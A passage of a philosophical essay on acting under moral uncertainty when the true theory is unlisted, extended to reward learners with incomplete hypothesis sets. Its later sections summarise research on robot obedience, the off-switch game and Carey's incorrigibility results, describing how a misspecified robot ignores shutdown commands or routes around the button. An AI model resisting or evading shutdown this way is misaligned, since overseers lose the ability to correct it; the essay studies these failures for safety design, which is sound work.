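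But the authority's credences depend on what it has thought of. If it thinks only about electricity and displaced villagers and overlooks the river, it will give almost no credence to a gap of 38 points, even though that is the right number and among those it considered.

The method also still requires value comparisons. Carr argues that it avoids comparing theories because it doesn't use them. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, objects that the difficulty of justifying value comparisons isn't specific to theories. The authority still has to say what would justify treating a possible wrong to a river as 38 times as large as a certain benefit to people. The reply nevertheless argues that agents can use Carr's method in practice.

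Incompleteness becomes a problem again, most clearly when the authority has to learn from experience. Suppose its panel rejects seven of eight projects that altered a watercourse. If the authority has separate credences about each project, it will think worse of those seven, but it can infer nothing about the dam unless it believes that altering a watercourse matters. That belief is a moral consideration, and the authority can fail to think of it just as it can fail to think of T3. MacAskill and colleagues already allow a "theory" on the list to be a single consideration, so dropping complete theories may only replace a list of theories with a list of considerations.

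The shorter entries still have an advantage. T3 is a rival to T1, so an authority that discovers T3 has to take credence from its existing theories. But the authority can accept both that rivers have claims and that people's benefits matter. It needn't reject what it already believed, though it must decide how much each consideration counts.

### If no theory could complete the list

So far the authority has assumed that there is a true theory to find. Moral indefinability is the view that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while also being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary rules as we want.

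One argument for this view is that moral intuitions evolved to help people cooperate in small groups, under several selection pressures that sometimes conflicted, so there is little reason to expect one set of principles to fit them all. The conflicts become obvious when people apply their intuitions to very large or unfamiliar problems. Most of us think killing children is terrible but not having them is fine. Yet many of us also think human extinction would be terrible even if it happened only because people stopped having children. A theory could accommodate these judgments with a rule that applies above a certain number of people, but any particular number would seem arbitrary.

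Another argument is that moral theories use concepts with no exact boundaries. We can recognize a table without a definition that separates tables from desks, benches and large flat rocks. If "welfare" or "harm" is like "table", every precise definition of it will probably give the wrong answer in some case.

If the view is correct, no list of precise theories will ever satisfy us. "None of the listed theories is true" might then be true even though there is no missing theory to discover. Some options could still be better than others. Damming the river, for example, could be seriously wrong even if nobody could ever state a satisfactory theory explaining why. The authority would then do better to treat T1 and T2 as rough guides, reliable for roads and schools but perhaps not for rivers, and to spend less effort looking for their replacement.

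The arguments don't establish that much. Philosophers might have failed to find a satisfactory theory only because ethics is hard. People also sometimes give up an intuition when they see what it conflicts with, so a theory that seems unacceptable today may seem acceptable later. And if moral claims describe facts that don't depend on us, the origin of our intuitions mostly shows that we are poor at detecting those facts. The true theory could be precise and still seem wrong to everyone. Moral indefinability is more plausible if moral claims are closer to preferences, since we don't expect a precise theory to explain everything a person likes to eat.

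### If moral uncertainty makes no difference

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden doubts that we need a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty. He agrees that one useful sense of "ought" depends on what an agent believes about the facts. In this sense, someone who reasonably mistakes rat poison for painkillers and gives it to a friend with a headache does what she ought to do. He calls an "ought" that also depends on the agent's moral uncertainty "super-subjective", and tentatively suggests that it has no important role.

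Hedden argues that the reasons for making allowances for factual ignorance don't carry over to moral ignorance. The agent may have had no way to discover what was in the bottle. But if people can know fundamental moral truths by reflection alone, nothing in principle prevents her from discovering those. She does have reasons to keep thinking about morality, but Hedden says these are ordinary reasons, which don't require a special "ought". The super-subjective "ought" would add only advice on how to hedge between theories, and he thinks wanting such advice is a kind of fetishism, because a good person cares about honesty and other people's wellbeing, not about minimizing her expected wrongness. He adds that even if moral ignorance sometimes excuses people, this doesn't show that they did what they ought to have done. A brutal upbringing can partly excuse a violent act, but there is no sense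 in which the person ought to have acted violently.

Missing theories weaken one part of Hedden's argument, because they make the truth less accessible than the argument suggests. An authority that has heard of T3 can at least reflect on whether it is true, but one that hasn't must first think of it. Missing theories also strengthen the charge of fetishism, which seems most damaging when the agent is hedging for a catch-all. An authority that modifies its plans because T2 might be true can do so out of concern for the villagers. If it modifies them only because some unlisted theory might be true, it has nothing in particular to care about except avoiding wrongdoing.

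Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* defends the opposite view with a story about a box. An honest angel who knows what is good tells Heloise that something very good will happen if she opens it. She then hears a squeal and realizes that the box contains either an azzip or a buzzip. She gives equal credence to two theories. On Theory A, which is true, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are reversed. She should obviously open the box.

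But suppose that what she ought to do depends only on the true theory and her beliefs about the facts. She thinks there is a 50% chance of an azzip, so opening the box is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and she should leave it closed. MEC leads to the same mistake if it uses that 50% under both theories. A defender of MEC can correct this by using the probability of an azzip given each theory. If Theory A is true, the angel must have brought an azzip, and if Theory B is true, a buzzip, so opening the box is worth +1 either way. Podgorski argues that people who think moral uncertainty is irrelevant have no similarly easy solution.

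The story also suggests that we can learn about a missing theory before anyone has stated it. Heloise knows the gift is good without knowing which theory makes it good. Similarly, if an adviser with an excellent record told the authority that the dam would be a terrible wrong, but couldn't explain why, the authority would have a reason to give the dam a low value under its catch-all. The adviser would probably be less reliable than an angel, but the authority wouldn't need to be certain. With 10% in the catch-all, expecting the weir to be more than 12.6 points better than the dam if T1 and T2 are both false would be enough to favour the weir.

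If Hedden is right, the authority does not need that threshold. What it ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, so if T3 is true, it ought to leave the river alone even if it has never thought of T3. The size of the catch-all and the number of reserved seats would not affect what it ought to do. The authority could still ask whether its moral beliefs fit the evidence and how to revise them when it hears of T3. It could also have a moral reason to look for new theories, since Hedden points out that the true theory will often favour further deliberation. He accepts that someone who has to act immediately may need to decide first and deliberate later, in which case the authority might build the dam and discover T3 only after the valley has been flooded.

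## Reward learners whose hypothesis set lacks the true reward

Some machines have a version of the river authority's problem. A designer who can't write down everything people care about may build a reward learner, a machine that infers from human behaviour which reward function to pursue. A reward function gives each option a number, and better options get higher numbers. Daniel Dewey described an early design, the value learner, in *Learning What to Value* (2011). It has a pool of possible reward functions, and the probability of each depends on what the machine has observed. Leaving out its planning for later steps, it chooses the option $A$ with the highest value of

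$$P(R_1 \mid D)\,R_1(A) + P(R_2 \mid D)\,R_2(A) + \dots + P(R_n \mid D)\,R_n(A)$$

Here $R_i(A)$ is the reward of $A$ according to reward function $R_i$, and $P(R_i \mid D)$ is that function's posterior probability, meaning its probability in light of the observations $D$. The sum has the same form as expected choiceworthiness, so most parts of the authority's problem have a counterpart:

| Moral decision-maker | Reward learner |
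|---|---|
| Moral theory | Candidate reward function |
| Credence in a theory | Posterior probability of a reward function |
| MEC | Maximizing expected reward |
| Listed theories | Hypothesis set |
| Missing theory | A reward function outside the hypothesis set |
| Catch-all | "None of these rewards" |
| Awareness growth | Enlarging the hypothesis set |

Most of the research on incomplete hypothesis sets concerns robots that learn people's preferences. Using it to advise a moral agent is an extrapolation, and so is using the literature on moral uncertainty to advise a robot's designer.

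### Machines with a list of moral theories

A few machines share features with both columns, because their designers give them moral theories. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* can follow MEC by training with expected choiceworthiness as its reward. Unlike Dewey's learner, it never revises its credences. Ecoffet and Lehman mention revising credences from experience as an ambitious direction for research. An agent with fixed credences can't become falsely certain of T1, as the authority did after hearing from its panel, but it also can't notice that all its theories fit badly.

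Ecoffet and Lehman use voting for theories that share no scale. In one method, each theory gets an equal budget of votes to use over a series of actions, and its votes are then weighted by its credence. Another method is a form of variance normalization, in which a catch-all that values every option equally doesn't affect the choice, just as under MEC.

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, leave the choice of theories to "stakeholders", such as a system's owners, its regulators or the people it affects. Their planner ranks a finite set of theories instead of giving them credences. It evaluates each decision in hindsight from every possible outcome. There is a ground for regret if the chosen action violated a theory, and another action would have avoided the violation and was less likely to lead to one. The planner selects the action with the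 lowest probability of such regret.

Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. With each death counted as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5, and waiting both hours has one of −8.4. If the stakeholders never thought of a theory on which theft is wrong in itself, no outcome would give the planner grounds to regret the theft as such. Looking back from every outcome protects against neglecting outcomes, but the planner can judge them only by the theories it has been given.

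### A person who always chooses c

An invented case shows what learning does when the true reward is missing. A person repeatedly chooses between three options and always picks c. The learner considers two reward functions:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The learner assumes that she picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(reward), a common model of someone who usually, but not always, chooses what she likes best. Under reward 1, the probability of c is $1/(e^3 + e + 1)$, or 4.2%. Under reward 2, it is $1/(1 + e^3 + 1)$, or 4.5%. Each choice of c multiplies the odds in favour of reward 2 by about 1.08. If the learner starts with even odds, then after 100 such choices the odds are about 1,800 to 1 in favour of reward 2, and the learner picks b for her.

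She has never chosen b. The learner favors reward 2 only because reward 1 makes b mildly attractive as well as a, which leaves slightly less probability for c. As with the panel's answers, credence concentrates on whichever hypothesis fits least badly.

The learner would have picked b before observing anything, since at even odds b has an expected reward of 2 and a has 1.5. The 100 choices only made it more confident. No evidence could lead it to pick c, because b beats c on both rewards. Likewise, no evidence could lead to the choice of leaving the river alone, because T1 and T2 both rank it last.

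Now suppose the learner also considers the hypothesis that she chooses at random, with a probability of one third for each option. It gives this hypothesis 50% and each reward function 25%. A single choice of c raises the random hypothesis to 88%, and another raises it to 98%. The learner has detected that its reward functions fit badly, but it wrongly attributes this to randomness in her choices because it has no reward function on which c is good. Her behaviour is perfectly regular. Someone who chose at random would pick c ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts.

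The learner's choice doesn't improve either. If the person's choices are random, they carry no information about her preferences, so rewards 1 and 2 become equally likely again and the learner still chooses b.

Enlarging the hypothesis set solves the problem quickly. Suppose the designer removes the random hypothesis after the 100 choices and adds reward 3, which gives c a reward of 3 and the others 0. Even if reward 3 starts with a probability of only 1%, two more choices of c raise that probability to about 80%, and the learner switches to c.

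### Estimating whether any hypothesis fits

Robotics researchers studied this problem with physical machines in the late 2010s. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that a learner can carefully track its uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct without considering that all of them may be wrong. In one example, a robot arm is carrying a cup, and a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot's hypotheses don't include distance from people, but her push also lowers the arm, so the robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

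To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues have the robot compare her push with the easiest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. A feature is a measurable aspect of the task, such as the cup's height above the table. If she wanted the cup lower, she would probably have pushed straight down. A sideways push that lowers the cup a little is an inefficient way to achieve that, which suggests that she wanted something else. The estimate is

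$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where $u$ is her actual push, $u^*$ is the easiest push with the same effect on the known features, and $k$ is the number of dimensions a push can have. A high $\hat{\beta}$ means that the known features explain the push well. The robot converts $\hat{\beta}$ into a probability that the push was about something it knows, and scales its learning accordingly. At a probability of 1 it learns as usual, and at 0 it learns nothing.

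To calibrate this, they asked 12 people to correct a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. They then calculated what $\hat{\beta}$ would have been if the robot's model had included different subsets of these features. $\hat{\beta}$ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017).

They then had 12 people, 10 of them with technical backgrounds, correct a robot on four household tasks. The robot's hypothesis set included the relevant feature in two of the tasks but not in the other two. Each person worked with a robot that learned from every push and with one that used $\hat{\beta}$, without knowing how either worked. When the feature was missing, the robot that used $\hat{\beta}$ came significantly closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two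 robots performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with $\hat{\beta}$ (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. Using $\hat{\beta}$ helped the robot avoid learning the wrong thing, but the robot still did not learn what the person wanted. Twelve participants are too few to rule out modest differences between the methods.

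*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to people who guide the arm through a whole movement. The robot assumes that a movement's probability is proportional to $\exp(-\beta \times \text{cost})$, where cost is negative reward, and estimates $\beta$ together with the person's preferences. At $\beta = 0$ the movements are random, and a high $\beta$ means that some combination of known features explains them well. In the three-option case, this robot would estimate a $\beta$ near 0, because that gives c its highest probability under either reward.

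Twelve people demonstrated moving a cup from a shelf to a table for a robot whose hypotheses used three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right preference with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among its features, the robot correctly had low confidence in every hypothesis.

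Two further tests exposed weaknesses. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently inferred from these that the person cared about the laptop. In the second, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a preference that the robot's hypothesis set did include. The ideal movement by the robot's measure was straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration could look like noise, and the robot identified the preference only by combining all 12 demonstrations.

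So a robot can have low confidence when no feature is missing, and high confidence when its hypothesis set is incomplete. Bobu and colleagues expect misplaced high confidence to become a bigger problem as hypothesis sets become more expressive, because a richer set can explain more behaviour for the wrong reason. This matters for current systems, whose designers often train neural networks on human judgments instead of choosing three features by hand. A robot with a richer set may need many more demonstrations before it can detect that no hypothesis explains them all.

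### Orders that no hypothesis explains

A robot with low confidence could either stop and ask for clarification or disregard the person's input. In the three-option case, disregarding her input would be a mistake because she wants c. The robot would do better to give her c, even without understanding why she wants it.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when a robot should follow an order it disagrees with. In their model, a person who knows her own preferences gives the robot orders but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates her preferences from her orders and takes the action that is best according to that estimate. They prove that if the robot's model is correct, the optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If she isn't perfectly rational, it does better, but only by sometimes disobeying her.

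The proof fails when features are missing. In simulations with 10 actions and preferences that normally depended on 10 features, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct set, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

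Part of the reason is that such a robot carries out an order only if it is best under some hypothesis in the robot's set. In the paper's example, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting of the two features makes the middle action the single best, so if a person orders it because of some third feature, the robot will override her. Surplus features let the robot make sense of more orders.

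Their remedy is a trial period. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one taken by itself, whether it would have followed that order on its best estimate of her preferences. With the kind of estimate they use, the answer should nearly always be yes if the robot's features are right. If the answer is often no, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In the simulations, this robot did better than an unmodified one when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. In the three-option case, the check works at once because neither reward would ever have led the robot to choose c. The robot therefore keeps following her orders and gives her c.

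These preferences and features were random numbers. Real features are often correlated, like the distances from the laptop and from the person's body, and a robot may then pass the check even though it lacks a feature.

### The off switch

Obedience matters most when the order is to shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximize the person's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. If the person is rational, she switches the robot off only when the action would be bad for her, so waiting is never worse for the robot than acting. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is the same reasoning as for the value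 of information, since the robot learns from her decision whether the action is good.

The result depends on what the robot has considered. Suppose a machine is about to build the dam, and its supervisor knows the true reward and can switch it off, which leaves the river alone. To keep the case simple, ignore the weir and treat the three moral theories as candidate rewards. (These sums are again illustrations.)

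| The machine's hypotheses | Act now | Wait for the supervisor | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 at 0.6, T2 at 0.4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| T1 at 0.54, T2 at 0.36, T3 at 0.1 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 4 |

With T3 in its set, the machine has a strong reason to wait, because the supervisor would save it from a loss of 40 if T3 is true. Without T3, every hypothesis favours the dam over leaving the river alone, so the machine expects to gain nothing by waiting. If it also thinks the supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing the switch by mistake, waiting is worth only 7.92, and it builds immediately. If T3 is true, the supervisor would have stopped the machine had it waited.

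Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to later work, and Carey (2017) took it up soon afterwards in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a model in which a person and a robot both pursue the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In Carey's games, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot has a 10% chance of having a programming error that reverses a sign, so that it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. The faulty robot's hypothesis set lacks −50, and it takes the risky action whatever the person says.

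The robot is faulty and the risky action is bad 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Since the person can never gain more than 2, none of her strategies has a positive expected value. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and so has no incentive to obey. The earlier theorems don't cover the faulty robot because they assume the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey notes that a mistaken prior could cause the same failure even if the reward function contained no error.

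The outcome improves if the designer hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which gives her a payoff of 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.9. But this protection disappears if the robot can bypass the state in which the button works.

Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot that works correctly shuts itself down, which benefits nobody. If the reward equals what the robot expects, on reaching the button, to gain by continuing, it still avoids the button whenever the detour offers even a slight benefit. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a robot that has no incentive to remove the module even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

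A robot that checks for misspecification still needs such a module. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a better action from a worse one, and always performs the worse one. When the person performs the better action, the robot registers only the one action it knows about. It therefore predicts her behaviour perfectly, passes the check proposed by Milli and colleagues, and keeps performing the worse action indefinitely.

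*Human Control* (2023) later proved that a reward learner will shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to, if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never requests an unneeded shutdown and that the learner knows what she has observed. A learner with an incomplete hypothesis set may fail the conditions that concern its knowledge.

### Who can answer, and what the answer is about

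Misspecification is easier to correct in a reward learner than in a moral agent. A reward learner with low confidence in its hypotheses can query the person who always picks c. She knows whether she likes c, and she is usually the best authority on her own preferences. The river authority can ask its panel whether the dam is wrong, but it has no agreed way to check the answers.

The learner's advantage is smaller if it asks the wrong question. A robot deciding between rewards 1 and 2 will naturally ask whether she prefers a or b. Her answer could settle the choice between those rewards without revealing anything about c. Bobu and colleagues say more research is needed on how to ask for varied input and how to show people what a robot has learned.

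A learner also has a designer who can add rewards to its hypothesis set, whereas the authority has to extend its own list. But designers add only the rewards they think of, so the learner's set may still be incomplete. Reward 3 was easy to add because anyone watching could see that the person wanted c, but no similar observation would show a designer that rivers have claims.

The two agents may also have different targets. Suppose everyone in the valley cares only about benefits to people, and a learner's hypothesis set contains their exact preferences. After observing them for years, the learner predicts their choices well and builds the dam. If its task is to do what they want, it has made no mistake, and T3 isn't a missing hypothesis. But if its task is to do what is right and T3 is true, building the dam was 40 points worse than leaving the river alone. No test of fit would have revealed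 this, because the learner's model of the residents was correct.

The supervisor at the off switch has the same limitation. Waiting for her decision protects the river only if she knows about T3 or would object to the dam for some other reason. Otherwise, she will let the machine proceed.

People's preferences can also change when they hear a moral argument, but Milli and colleagues and Carey both assume that the person's reward stays fixed. If the residents came to believe that rivers have claims and started opposing dams, a learner with that assumption would have to explain their old and new choices with a single reward. It might conclude that they choose carelessly, even though the residents would think they had learned something.

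### Lessons for moral agents

The authority can borrow the idea that its evidence may be noise. Suppose the authority had a 50% credence, before its panel accepted 10 of the 20 projects, that the panel's answers would be like coin tosses, unrelated to which theory is true. The answers would raise that credence to about 90%, and the authority's credence in T1 would rise from 60% to only 64%, instead of 99.99%. A credence in T3 of about 3.9%, instead of 7.3%, would then be enough to favour the weir.

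This prevents false confidence, but it also leads the authority to dismiss the panel. The panel's objections to seven of the eight projects that altered a watercourse were the best clue to the missing theory, and an authority that attributed them to carelessness would have no reason to look for a pattern. When its credence that the answers are noisy rises, the authority should examine them more closely.

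The laptop experiment suggests how to choose cases for the panel. If most dams in the archive also displaced poor villagers, T2 can explain the panel's objections even if the panel actually cares about the rivers, and the authority may become wrongly confident in T2. It should therefore look for cases where a dam harms a river without displacing anyone, such as a dam in an uninhabited valley. To find such cases, the authority needs some idea of what the other consideration might be, but much less than a full statement of T3.

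The advice to include surplus features applies less well to moral theories. A robot can learn from repeated orders that a feature doesn't matter and reduce its weight to almost nothing. A moral agent doesn't receive comparable corrections that people agree on, so a longer list of theories is safer for her only if she has some other way to limit fanaticism.

Carey's argument bears on when to seek advice. If an authority consults outsiders only when its own theories give it a reason to, it will tend not to consult them when those theories are wrong in the same direction. It could instead adopt a rule requiring outside review before any large and permanent project, however confident it is. Like the shutdown module, the rule would not depend on the calculation it is meant to check. The comparison is imperfect because a robot's supervisor usually knows what she wants, while the reviewers may be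 as wrong about morality as the authority.

### Lessons for designers

Adding the hypothesis "none of these rewards" doesn't necessarily make a learner more cautious. If the hypothesis gives every option the same value, or gives each option the average of its values under the listed rewards, it doesn't affect which option the learner chooses. It can also fail to make a machine with an off switch wait. If the dam-building machine assigns 10% probability to a hypothesis that values the dam at 0, acting and waiting are both worth 7.2, and a 1% chance of a mistaken shutdown is enough to make it act.

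Suppose instead that the 10% is evenly divided between rewards that give the dam 40 and rewards that give it −40. Acting is still worth 7.2, because the opposed rewards cancel. Waiting is now worth 9.2, because the supervisor would allow the good dam and prevent the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine that can learn nothing more can replace its uncertainty with an average. But a machine that can wait for information has to consider how far the possible rewards differ. It must also believe that the supervisor can recognise a reward missing from the machine's set.

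In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The designer therefore has to decide how large to make a catch-all, just as the authority does, and has no obvious better way to decide.

Designers also have a problem of units. If someone's preferences are twice as strong but her choices are half as sensitive to them, her behaviour is the same, so designers can't tell strength from sensitivity by observing her choices. Bobu and colleagues handle this by requiring the feature weights to form a vector of length 1. This makes estimates of $\beta$ comparable across hypotheses, but it is a convention, like the normalizations philosophers use to put moral theories on one scale. When a designer adds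 a new feature and rescales the weights, the convention partly determines how much the new feature can count against the old ones.
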